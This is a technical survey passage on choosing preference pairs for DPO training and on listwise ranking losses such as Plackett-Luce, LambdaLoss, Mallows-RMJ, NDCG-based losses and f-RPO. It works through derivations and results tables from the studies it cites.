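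Putting all the items in order from favourites alone is harder still. Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, allow an algorithm to misorder two items only if their utilities differ by less than ε. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of answers it needs in the worst case grows as

$$\frac{V}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ with full rankings},\qquad \frac{V}{P_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ with favourites only},$$

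where V is an upper bound on the variance of the noise and $P_{\min}$ is the chance that the least popular item wins. This chance can't exceed 1/K, so favourites require at least about K times as many answers. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, $P_{\min}$ is 1/15. Two poor responses are especially hard to order this way, because the rater reveals something about them only on the rare occasions when one of them wins.

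Choosing which pair to keep can involve a trade-off between bias and precision. Keeping one random pair from each ranking is consistent, but each ranking is then worth only one comparison, whereas the best-worst pair from four similar responses is worth 3.4. Khetan and Oh note that with few samples, an inconsistent method can have the smaller error because its estimates vary less. A developer with a few thousand short rankings might therefore do better with best-worst pairs, despite their bias. As the dataset grows, random pairs eventually become more accurate, unless the developer can correct that bias.

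## Choosing which pairs to use when training accepts only pairs

Standard DPO accepts only pairs, so a developer with four ranked responses, or two hundred scored ones, has to decide which two to train on. Pairing the best response with the worst works well with only four or five candidates, but with hundreds, the lowest-scoring response is a poor choice for the rejected one. The quality of the chosen response usually matters more than how bad the rejected one is. Nearly all the evidence uses labels from reward models or language model judges, so it applies less directly to human rankings.

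### Why developers pick the extremes

The strongest reason to use the best-worst pair is that its order is usually right. Suppose a reward model's score is a response's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same spread. If we pick two responses at random, the worse one gets the higher score 25% of the time. For the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of four responses, this falls to about 11%, and of sixteen, to about 1%. Systematic errors don't shrink like this. If the reward model overrates long answers, picking the extremes tends to pair a long answer with a short one.

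Finding the best and worst responses also takes few comparisons. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) points out that picking the best of several responses is much easier than ranking them all. If the judgments are consistent, a knockout tournament finds the best of sixteen responses in 15 comparisons. Finding both the best and the worst takes 22 in total, while a full ranking can take 45 or more.

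DPO doesn't use the size of the gap between two responses. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows that every pair has the same weight, one half, at the start of training, and that a pair's weight shrinks as the model learns to separate its two responses. Developers also expect a clear contrast to teach the model more, but a wide gap can help only because the label is more reliable or because the two texts differ in more useful ways.

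### What DPO learns from a set of pairs

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out which model minimises the DPO loss for a given way of choosing pairs. Let $\pi_w(y\mid x)$ be the probability that y appears as the chosen response to prompt x, and $\pi_l(y\mid x)$ the probability that it appears as the rejected one. If the two responses in each pair are independent draws, the best model is

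$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

To see why, take two responses, y and y′. The data contain y over y′ with probability $\pi_w(y)\,\pi_l(y')$ and y′ over y with probability $\pi_w(y')\,\pi_l(y)$. The odds that y is the chosen one are therefore

$$\frac{\pi_w(y)/\pi_l(y)}{\pi_w(y')/\pi_l(y')}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model in which each response has weight $\pi_w/\pi_l$. DPO matches these odds when $\beta h(y)$ equals $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ plus a constant, which gives the formula above. The raters' judgments don't have to follow the Bradley-Terry model.

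Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen responses largely set the limit on what DPO can achieve. For example, if β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the formula reduces to $\pi_w$, so the trained model imitates the chosen responses. But the formula treats chosen and rejected responses symmetrically, so the claim that the chosen ones matter more depends on experiments.

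The same formula also suggests that the ideal rejected responses are fairly ordinary. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, assume that the chosen responses come from the reference model and ask which rejected responses would lead DPO to a target model $\pi^*$. Their answer is

$$\frac{\pi_l(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{-\beta}.$$

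Suppose the target model makes one response 1,000 times less likely than the reference model does and leaves another's probability unchanged. With β at 0.1, the first should appear among the rejected responses only about twice as often as it otherwise would, relative to the second. A developer can't apply this calculation directly because the target model is unknown, but the result doesn't support searching for the worst possible response.

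### The reward implied by the best and worst of K samples

We can apply Pan and colleagues' result to best-worst pairs. Suppose the reference model produces K responses, a reward model scores them, and there are no ties. Let F be a response's percentile, the share of the model's responses to that prompt that score lower. A response is the best of K if the other K − 1 all score below it, which has probability $F^{K-1}$. It is the worst if they all score above it, which has probability $(1-F)^{K-1}$. Any of the K samples could be the best or the worst, so

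$$\pi_w=K\,F^{K-1}\,\pi_{\text{ref}},\qquad \pi_l=K\,(1-F)^{K-1}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}.$$

The implied reward is the logarithm of their ratio:

$$\log\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_l}=(K-1)\log\frac{F}{1-F}.$$

With K = 4, a response at the 90th percentile gets 3 × log 9, or about 6.6, and one at the median gets 0. These values are the same whether the two responses scored 8.1 and 8.0 or 9 and 4. Best-worst pairs therefore teach the model where each response ranks among its possible answers to the prompt, but they discard the size of the score gaps (a later section covers losses that use the gap).

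Replacing the worst response with a random one changes the implied reward to $(K-1)\log F$, plus a constant. The table compares the two rewards for K = 4, with each shifted so that the median response gets zero.

| Percentile of the response | Best against worst | Best against random |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | −6.6 | −4.8 |
| 50th | 0 | 0 |
| 90th | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| 99th | 13.8 | 2.0 |

If the rejected response is chosen at random, the model still learns to avoid poor answers. But the reward hardly distinguishes a good answer from an excellent one, because good answers are often the rejected response too.

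These figures are only a guide, because the theorem assumes independent draws, and the best and worst responses from one list are not independent. If the chosen response were the best of one list of four and the rejected response the worst of another, the chosen one would score lower in 1 pair out of 70, and these reversals would keep the implied reward finite. Within a single list there are no reversals, because a reward model never scores the worst response above the best. Pukdee and colleagues show that training can then keep lowering the loss by widening every gap, so there is no finite solution unless something limits the rewards. With that limit, the solution quickly approaches the independent case as the number of samples grows.

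Even the independent formula implies a larger change than training can produce. With K = 4 and β = 0.1, the probability of a response at the 90th percentile would have to increase relative to that of a median response by a factor of about 4 × 10²⁸. Training stops long before that, so the formula is more useful for showing which responses gain probability and which lose it.

Human labels behave differently because they are noisy. A person who ranks four nearly equal responses may put any of them first, so each is chosen and rejected about equally often and the implied rewards are close to zero. When the responses differ greatly in quality, the order is stable and the implied rewards are larger. The noise therefore preserves some information about the size of the gaps, although best-worst selection still biases the estimates, as the previous section showed.

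### Changing one side of the pair at a time

Pan and colleagues tested how much each side of a pair matters by training Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, on prompts from two public datasets. Each prompt had five responses from various models, ranked by a reward model. In one set of experiments, the researchers always used the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one. In the other, they always used the worst response as the rejected one and varied the chosen one.

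The results are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length. A language model judge compares the trained model's answers with those of a reference model. Before DPO, the model's win rate was 12.7%.

| Chosen | Rejected | Open Assistant 2 (4,603 prompts) | UltraFeedback (41,633 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
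| Best | High | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

On UltraFeedback, changing the chosen response moved the win rate by almost 11 points, compared with about 3 for changing the rejected response. Pairing the best response with the second-best worked better than pairing the second-best with the worst, even though the gap between the responses was much narrower. But pairing the best with the worst gave the highest win rate on both datasets, so the experiment supports this usual choice for a list of five responses.

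A further experiment varied the size of the gap and the quality of the chosen response separately. Raising the reward score of the chosen responses by two or three points, while holding the gap roughly constant, improved the win rate by 7 to 9 percentage points. Widening the gap by 1.6 to 3.2 points, with the same chosen responses, improved the win rate by only 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points.

Many of these responses came from other models, which may exaggerate the importance of the chosen response, because a model can learn a lot by imitating a stronger one. When Pan and colleagues trained only on the best UltraFeedback responses, with no rejected ones, the win rate was 35.8, almost as high as with best-worst pairs.

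Imitation was less dependable when the model learned from its own responses. In *RS-DPO*, Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled sixteen responses per prompt from a version of Llama-2-7B and scored them with a reward model. On one set of prompts, training only on the highest-scoring responses left the AlpacaEval win rate at 60.2%, where it had started, while training on best-worst pairs raised it to 72.5%. On another set, the win rate reached 68.2% with the highest-scoring responses alone and 69.2% with the pairs.

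### Best against random

Khaki and colleagues also paired the best response with a random one. This did about as well as pairing it with the worst on only one of the two benchmarks, although Pan and colleagues cite the results as evidence that the two choices perform about equally. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers from 1 to 10, the best-worst pairs did better both times, and the best-random pairs left the model slightly below its starting score of 5.12. All the labels below came from reward models.

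| Prompts and benchmark | Best against worst | Best against random |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness, AlpacaEval | 72.5% | 70.0% |
| WebGPT, AlpacaEval | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| Anthropic helpfulness, MT-Bench | 5.34 | 5.07 |
| WebGPT, MT-Bench | 5.24 | 5.04 |

Each AlpacaEval figure has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so neither difference is strong evidence. A random response is sometimes nearly as good as the best one, and Khaki and colleagues suggest that pairing two such similar responses makes training noisier.

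The amount of data may also matter. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models, instead of chat models, on labels from an existing reward model. Best-worst pairs gave higher accuracy than best-random pairs when there were few pairs, but about the same accuracy when there were many. The wide gap in a best-worst pair makes it more informative, but enough best-random pairs eventually cover the same comparisons, plus those between middling and good responses that best-worst pairs leave out.

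Khaki and colleagues did better still by keeping every pair whose reward gap exceeded a threshold. On the Anthropic prompts, a threshold of 1.7 gave 32,640 pairs from 10,300 prompts, and training on them produced an AlpacaEval win rate of 74.2% and an MT-Bench score of 5.49. The method kept its advantage on MT-Bench when they cut the data to the same number of pairs as the best-worst set. Lowering the threshold to 1.4 doubled the data and raised the win rate on the Anthropic prompts to 79.7%, but on the WebGPT prompts, with the same reward model, the win rate fell from 74.9% to 67.6%.

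### Larger pools and the very worst response

Pairing the highest-scored response with the lowest loses its advantage when there are hundreds of candidates. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, sampled 200 responses per prompt from each of four models and scored them with a reward model. For each prompt, they picked out the highest and lowest scores, the mean, and the points one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. They trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairings of these seven positions.

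Rejecting a response two standard deviations below the mean score usually worked best. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing it with a response two standard deviations above the mean gave an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 48.2%. Xiao and colleagues compare this with 45.2% for the usual recipe, which pairs the best and worst of only five samples. The advantage is uncertain, because an earlier group reported 48.2% for the same model with the usual recipe. The comparison within the large pool is more convincing. When the chosen response was the highest-scoring one, the win rate was 43.1% if they rejected the lowest-scoring response and 48.1% if they rejected a response two standard deviations below the mean.

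They repeated part of the experiment with 400 samples per prompt. In each row below, the chosen response is the highest-scoring of the 400.

| Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% |
| One standard deviation below | 48.3% |
| Mean | 48.2% |
| One standard deviation above | 42.3% |
| Two standard deviations above | 28.4% |

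Rejected responses scoring anywhere from the mean to two standard deviations below it worked about equally well. Performance was worse when the rejected response was the very worst or too close in quality to the best. Xiao and colleagues recommend a simpler recipe, which pairs the best of all the samples with the worst of five random ones, as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean. For normally distributed scores, the worst of five is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, but the recipe still works because that is well within the effective range. With this recipe, performance generally improved as the pool of samples grew from 5 to 200.

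The lowest of hundreds of responses probably does so badly as the rejected response because it has an obvious defect, such as broken formatting or an irrelevant answer. The model then learns to avoid a fault that it rarely has, and the pair soon loses most of its weight in training. Wrong labels can't explain the result, since a reward model rarely misorders the best and worst of 200 responses. Xiao and colleagues blame overfitting, because pairs of extremes had the lowest training loss of the six sets whose loss they tracked but did not produce the best model. They also argue that the reward gap becomes so large that the loss saturates, but the reward model's scores never enter the DPO loss.

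### Moderate gaps and difficult pairs

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, found a similar pattern with a language model as judge. The judge scored eight responses per prompt from 0 to 9, half of them from the model in training and half from other models. Training on pairs whose scores differed by two or three gave average benchmark results 1.3 points higher than training on pairs that differed by one, and 5.4 points higher than training on pairs that differed by four or more. The quality of the chosen response had a larger effect. Among pairs with similar gaps, those whose chosen response scored at least 8 gave results 9.4 points higher than those whose chosen response scored 6 or less.

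The pairs with wide gaps may have done badly partly because of where their responses came from. He and colleagues also tested pairs in which the chosen response always came from another model and the rejected one from the model in training. Models trained on these pairs averaged 15.9 on three benchmarks, compared with 29.4 when either source could supply the chosen response. The model can learn to tell the sources apart instead of learning what makes an answer good. The same problem could explain some of the loss with wide gaps if those pairs often combined a strong outside response with one of the model's own. This arrangement isn't always harmful, since Pan and colleagues trained on a similar combination without a collapse, generating new rejected responses as training went on.

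Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend keeping the pairs with the smallest gaps. This seems like the opposite advice because they measure a different gap. They take a model that has already been through preference training and compute $\beta[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]$, the difference between the rewards implied by its probabilities. A small value means that this model has barely learned to separate the two responses, even if a judge would score them far apart. Training a new model on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps beat training on all the pairs in more than two thirds of the tests.

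This is the only one of these studies to test a selection rule directly on human preferences, because one of its four datasets, SHP, has human labels. Qi and colleagues justify the rule by showing that pairs with small gaps have more weight in DPO's updates. That is true for the model used to measure the gaps, but a new model starts with equal weight on every pair. The rule also ranks pairs with negative gaps first, and these are pairs where the measuring model scores the rejected response higher. Some of them are difficult pairs and others are probably labelling mistakes, so the method is riskier when labels are unreliable.

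### Which pair to use

Most of these results are compatible if we separate the two ways of widening the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Improving the chosen response helps in almost every experiment. Picking a worse rejected response helps only while it still prevents labelling errors and near-ties, which is why rejecting the worst of four or five works well. In a large pool, responses well above the worst are already bad enough to make the label reliable, and the ones below them are mostly unusual failures.

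| Situation | Pairs to use | Source of labels in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five responses per prompt | Best against worst | Reward model |
| About sixteen responses | All pairs above a moderate score gap, or best against worst for simplicity | Reward model |
| Hundreds of responses | Best of all against the worst of five random ones | Reward model |
| Whole-number scores from a judge | A chosen response that scores 8 or 9, with a gap of two or three points | Language model judge |
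| A short list that people ranked | All pairs, weighted as in the previous section | No direct comparison |

If even the best response to a prompt is poor, dropping the prompt or generating more responses is better than looking for a worse one to reject. Coarse scoring scales produce ties for the best and worst responses. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* picks one of the tied top responses at random and up to two of the tied bottom ones, so a prompt can supply two pairs.

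Pukdee and colleagues advise using longer lists when human labels are scarce. In their experiment, which used reward-model labels, 2,048 pairs from lists of sixteen gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs from lists of two. But the longer lists contain 32,768 responses in total, and the shorter ones contain 16,384. People would have to read twice as many responses for the same accuracy, so the advice suits images or short answers better than long responses.

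For human rankings of four responses, using all six pairs avoids the selection bias and takes no extra work from the raters. The best-worst pair is a reasonable alternative if repeated judgments show that the order of the middle responses is close to random. Selecting pairs with a high-scoring chosen response requires scores as well as rankings.

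## Training on the whole list and comparing it with pairs

Researchers have proposed several losses that use every response in a ranked list, and most report better results than training on the best-worst pair. The size of the improvement is uncertain because part of it comes from changes to the loss that also help with pairs, and part of it disappears when the evaluation corrects for answer length. Almost all the rankings came from reward models rather than people, so these experiments provide little evidence about how much of a human ranking is worth keeping.

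### Losses that use every response

All the losses start from the same number for each response, $s_k=\beta h(y_k)$, which is DPO's reward without the part that depends only on the prompt. The simplest loss applies DPO to every pair in the list and averages the results, as the InstructGPT team did for its reward model. The Plackett-Luce loss treats the same order as a series of choices. Neither loss uses scores. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two lists scored (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.50, 0.49). The first has a clear winner and a clear loser, and the second is almost a three-way tie, but both losses treat the two lists identically.

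The softmax loss does use the scores. If $\psi_k$ is the score of response k, between 0 and 1, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{softmax}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\psi_k}{\sum_j\psi_j}\,\log\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The softmax loss reaches its minimum when the weights $e^{s_k}$ are proportional to the scores. Training would stop separating two responses scored 0.8 and 0.5 once their weights reached a ratio of 1.6 to 1. This preference is weak, and it gets weaker near the top of a long list. Liu and colleagues scored each response by its average chance of beating the responses in its list. If the reward model were certain of every comparison, the best two of eight would score about 0.94 and 0.81, so the loss would favour the first by only 1.15 to 1.

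### LambdaLoss

LambdaLoss comes from research on search engines, where a mistake in the first few results matters more than one further down. It multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\lambda}=-\sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j}\Delta_{ij}\,\log\sigma(s_i-s_j),\qquad \Delta_{ij}=\big|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\big|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|.$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the position of response i when we sort the list by the model's current values of s. The first factor measures how far apart the two scores are. The second is largest when one response is at the top and the other is far below it. Their product is how much discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a standard measure of ranking quality, would change if the two responses swapped places.

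For the list scored (0.99, 0.50, 0.01), the first factor for the top and bottom responses is $2^{0.99}-2^{0.01}$, or 0.979. If the model already ranks the responses correctly, the second factor is 1/log 2 − 1/log 4, or 0.721. The weight is the product of the two, 0.71. In the near-tied list, the first factor is only 0.0196 and the weight is 0.014.

| Pair | Weight for scores 0.99, 0.50, 0.01 | Weight for scores 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 |
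|---|---|---|
| First and third | 0.71 | 0.014 |
| First and second | 0.30 | 0.005 |
| Second and third | 0.08 | 0.002 |

The near-tied list therefore has about a fiftieth of the influence. (These figures use natural logarithms. With base 2, every weight is about 30% smaller, which is equivalent to a lower learning rate.)

The weights also change during training. If the model ranks the worst response of the first list at the top, followed by the best and then the middle one, the weight for the middle and worst responses rises from 0.08 to 0.29. A pair's weight depends on where the model ranks the other responses, which makes LambdaLoss a listwise loss even though its formula is a sum over pairs.

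When the rankings are noisy, this weighting has some of the same bias as the best-worst pair. It favours comparisons with the lowest-scored responses, which breaks the equal-weight rule for consistent estimates under Plackett-Luce. This is mainly a concern with human rankings.

### The Mallows-RMJ loss

Mallows models assume a central ranking and make other rankings less likely the further they are from it. Tang and Feng use a version called Mallows-RMJ, after its measure of distance, the reverse major index. It has a simple formula for the chance that a rater picks the response in rth place among the K on offer:

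$$P(r\text{th})=\frac{\phi^{\,r-1}}{1+\phi+\dots+\phi^{K-1}},\qquad 0<\phi<1.$$

With φ = 0.5 and four responses ranked A, B, C and D, Mallows-RMJ gives them chances of 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15 of being picked as best. Plackett-Luce gives the same chances when their weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1. If the rater sees only A and D, Plackett-Luce gives A an 8/9 chance, but Mallows-RMJ gives it 2/3. Mallows-RMJ uses only the order of the responses shown, not how much they differ in quality, and A is now just one place above D.

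When the rater ranks the top k of K responses, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMJ}}=-\log\phi(x)\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}(K-i)\,\sigma(s_{i+1}-s_i)+\sum_{j=k+1}^{K}\sigma(s_j-s_k)\right].$$

Each σ term smoothly approximates a value that is 1 if the model ranks two responses in the wrong order and 0 if it ranks them correctly. The factor −log φ(x) gives more weight to prompts on which preferences are likely to be consistent. Tang and Feng estimate it from how concentrated the model's next-word predictions are, so it contains no information from raters.

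When the model has a pair badly wrong, DPO pushes hard to correct it. The Mallows-RMJ loss pushes hardest when the two values are equal, and hardly at all when they are far apart in either direction. If the model has a pair wrong by 3, the push is 0.95 in DPO and 0.045 in Mallows-RMJ, before the prompt factor. The weaker push limits the damage from mislabelled pairs, but it may also make the model slow to correct serious mistakes.

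The table compares the first training step for four responses ranked A, B, C, D. Losses that need scores use 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The pattern within each row matters more than the overall size of its values, which also depends on the learning rate.

| Loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-worst pair | +0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| All pairs, averaged | +0.25 | +0.08 | −0.08 | −0.25 |
| Plackett-Luce, full ranking | +0.75 | +0.42 | −0.08 | −1.08 |
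| Plackett-Luce, top two | +0.75 | +0.42 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Softmax | +0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| LambdaLoss, if the model's order is already right | +0.25 | +0.01 | −0.09 | −0.17 |
| Mallows-RMJ, any number of places | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The last row shows that the first step of the Mallows-RMJ loss is the same whether the rater names only a favourite or ranks all four responses. The term that puts A above B pushes B down by 0.75, and the terms that put B above C and D push it back up by only 0.50, so B at first falls as much as D does. The order below first place matters only after training has spread the values of s apart.

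### Eight responses per prompt

Liu and colleagues compared all of these losses except Mallows-RMJ in one of the first systematic studies. They trained T5-large, a 770-million-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts and give helpful answers in dialogues. For each prompt, the model produced eight responses and a reward model compared every pair. They then measured how often another language model, PaLM 2, preferred the trained model's responses to the reference responses in the dataset.

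| Loss | Reddit summaries | Helpful dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 67.1% | 44.8% |
| Plackett-Luce | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| Softmax | 58.6% | 28.9% |
| LambdaLoss | 68.3% | 47.9% |

All the losses used the same eight responses, so the differences come from the losses. Plackett-Luce did no better than DPO trained on all pairs. LambdaLoss did best, but the 95% confidence intervals extend about one point on either side, so only its lead on dialogues is clear. With an 11-billion-parameter model, LambdaLoss led DPO trained on all pairs by 1.4 points on summaries and 1.0 on dialogues.

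Human evaluators also preferred LambdaLoss. When they saw one summary from each of three models, they chose the one from the LambdaLoss model 40% of the time, the one from the all-pairs model 19% and the one from the Plackett-Luce model 16%. The rest were ties. For dialogues, the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%.

Results got worse when Liu and colleagues held either factor of the LambdaLoss weight constant. LambdaLoss was also the only method that improved steadily as they lengthened the lists from two responses to eight, although most of the others did better with more than two. They measured this with the reward model that had labelled the training data, so the results partly show how well each loss passes on that model's scoring.

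The study never tested best-worst pairs, so it doesn't show whether whole lists are better. Its lists of two contained ordinary samples, which tend to be closer in quality than the best and worst of eight.

### Training on ranked choices

Tang and Feng did make that comparison for their approach, ranked choice preference optimization. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, and sampled five responses to each of about 64,000 prompts. A reward model ranked the five. According to the paper's appendix, the DPO baseline used the top and bottom responses, and the ranked-choice methods used the same rankings cut to the required depth.

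The results include two versions of the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, one of them corrected for answer length, and a win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems. GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers. SimPO, included for comparison, is a pairwise method that replaces DPO's reward with the average log-probability per token.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | Training hours |
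|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best-worst pair | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 | 1.5 |
| DPO, all pairs from the top-two ranking | 33.0 | 38.5 | 29.6 | 11.5 |
| SimPO | 44.2 | 38.8 | 33.5 | not reported |
| Mallows-RMJ, best-worst pair | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 | 1.5 |
| Plackett-Luce, favourite of five | 41.3 | 48.1 | 35.6 | 3.5 |
| Plackett-Luce, top two of five | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 | 3.5 |
| Mallows-RMJ, top two of five | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 | 3.5 |

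Mallows-RMJ with the top two responses beat DPO by almost 13 points on the raw win rate. With length controlled, its lead was only 0.7 points, and Plackett-Luce with the top two was 1.1 points behind DPO. Language model judges tend to favour longer answers, so much of the raw improvement probably comes from length. SimPO, which trains on pairs, had the highest length-controlled score.

Much of the improvement also comes from the choice of loss. Mallows-RMJ scored 8.5 points higher than DPO on the raw win rate when both were trained on the same best-worst pairs, and moving from that pair to the top two of five added another 4.3. On Arena-Hard, switching the loss accounted for 3.9 of the 4.6 points gained. Most of the advantage over DPO is therefore not evidence for keeping the rest of the list.

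The result was less favourable when GPT-5-mini judged Arena-Hard. DPO scored 25.9%, Mallows-RMJ with the top two 25.8%, Plackett-Luce with the top two 24.9%, and Mallows-RMJ on best-worst pairs 27.4%. All the confidence intervals overlap.

Results for other models were mixed too. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, Mallows-RMJ with the top two had a length-controlled win rate of 29.6%, against 23.3% for DPO, but the two methods were level on Arena-Hard. For Gemma-2-9B, Mallows-RMJ had a higher raw win rate than DPO but a lower length-controlled one.

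Ranking more than two of the five responses did not clearly help:

| Places ranked (Mallows-RMJ) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.2 | 51.2 | 36.3 |
| 2 | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 |
| 3 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 37.7 |
| 4 (the full order) | 39.9 | 51.1 | 37.4 |

The standard error of the raw win rates is about 1.7 points, and the Arena-Hard results have confidence intervals of about two points either side. Tang and Feng suggest that lower ranks are harder to judge and so add noise. The loss itself could be another reason, since its early steps barely depend on how many ranks it uses. This isn't true of Plackett-Luce, but it also gained nothing from using a second rank. The raw win rate rose mainly when the loss compared the top-ranked response with four others instead of one, whether or not it ranked those four.

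### Training directly on a measure of ranking quality

Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, train on normalised DCG, or NDCG. This is the DCG of the model's current order divided by the highest DCG possible for the list:

$$\text{NDCG}=\frac{1}{\text{DCG}_{\max}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{2^{\psi_k}-1}{\log_2(1+\tau_k)}.$$

A perfect order has an NDCG of 1. For four responses scored 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, swapping the top two lowers NDCG to 0.973, while swapping the bottom two lowers it only to 0.996. Training on NDCG therefore concentrates on the top of the list. Unlike DPO, it also doesn't reward widening a gap once the order is right.

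NDCG can't serve as a loss directly, because it stays flat until two responses change places and then jumps. Permutative Preference Alignment (PPA) replaces the exact sort with a soft one, in which each response has a probability of landing in each position. A simpler alternative, ApproxNDCG, estimates each position as

$$\hat\tau_j=1+\sum_{i\neq j}\sigma\big(\alpha(s_i-s_j)\big),$$

which approaches the true count of higher-placed responses as α grows.

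Each prompt had nine responses, four from an existing dataset and five from a version of Llama-3-8B. Zhao and colleagues kept eight per prompt, always including the two with the highest reward scores and the two with the lowest. The next table gives the average win rate against the starting model over four evaluations. The Mistral results come from an earlier version of the paper, Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024), *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, which used a different name for PPA.

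| Loss | Qwen2-0.5B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, best-worst pair | 57.1 | 67.4 |
| DPO, best against each of the others | 58.1 | 79.2 |
| DPO, all pairs | 58.7 | 78.3 |
| Plackett-Luce | 58.2 | 79.4 |
| LambdaLoss | 58.8 | 80.7 |
| PPA | 60.2 | 80.9 |

Training the larger model on all eight responses, rather than only the best and worst, raised its average score by at least 11 points with each of these losses. Changing the loss made a difference of less than three points. This is the strongest result in favour of keeping the whole list, although one of the four evaluations used the reward model that had labelled the training data.

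The results don't show that NDCG is the right target. Performance tended to fall when Zhao and colleagues made the soft sort more accurate. They suggest that a closer approximation brings back the flat stretches, where the model learns nothing, and forces an order on good responses with nearly equal scores. ApproxNDCG averaged only 77.5 on Mistral, below DPO trained on all pairs.

Zhou, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking*, also train on NDCG and report better results than earlier methods. They sort with a fixed network of soft swaps between neighbouring items. They also replace DPO's reward with the average log-probability per token, plus an adjustment for rank, so comparing their method with ordinary DPO tests several changes at once.

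### Separating winners from losers

The newest comparison is in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026). Its method, f-RPO, groups the responses in a ranking into winners and losers and trains the model to tell the two groups apart. A response in the middle of the ranking appears in both groups. In one version, based on reverse KL divergence, the ideal reward is the logarithm of the ratio of how often a response is a winner to how often it is a loser. The same ratio determines what DPO learns from a set of pairs.

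Another version, based on total variation, has a particularly simple form. For five ranked responses, adding up the winner and loser roles gives

$$\mathcal{L}=-\tfrac12\big[0.40\,\sigma(s_1)+0.26\,\sigma(s_2)+0.07\,\sigma(s_3)-0.19\,\sigma(s_4)-0.54\,\sigma(s_5)\big].$$

The loss raises the probabilities of the top three responses and lowers those of the bottom two. It never subtracts one response's value from another's, so each response's probability changes relative to the reference model and independently of the rest of the list. Haldar and colleagues prove that the ideal rewards never reverse the true order, but they assume the rankings contain no errors.

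They trained models that had no earlier instruction training and measured how often each one's answers beat those of its own starting model.

| Loss | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce | 56.5% | 51.3% | 68.9% | 48.6% |
| Mallows-RMJ, ranked choice | 58.8% | 61.7% | 83.2% | 50.8% |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 70.1% | 69.1% | 88.3% | 51.2% |
| f-RPO, total variation | 81.2% | 65.8% | 94.8% | 55.3% |

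The f-RPO versions had higher win rates than both alternatives on all four models. The only correction for length was telling the judge not to prefer an answer merely because it was longer. Training lasted only about 105 updates on 1,675 prompts, so the results may favour losses that change a model quickly. The table includes no pairwise method, so it doesn't show whether any of these losses produces better answers than DPO.

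Haldar and colleagues compared DPO with Plackett-Luce only on how well the trained model's probabilities reproduced the reward model's ranking of a fixed set of responses. They measured this with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no relationship.

| Training | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | −0.043 | 0.439 |
| DPO on pairs | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.448 |
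| Plackett-Luce | 0.113 | 0.047 | 0.453 |
| f-RPO, total variation | 0.149 | 0.129 | 0.486 |

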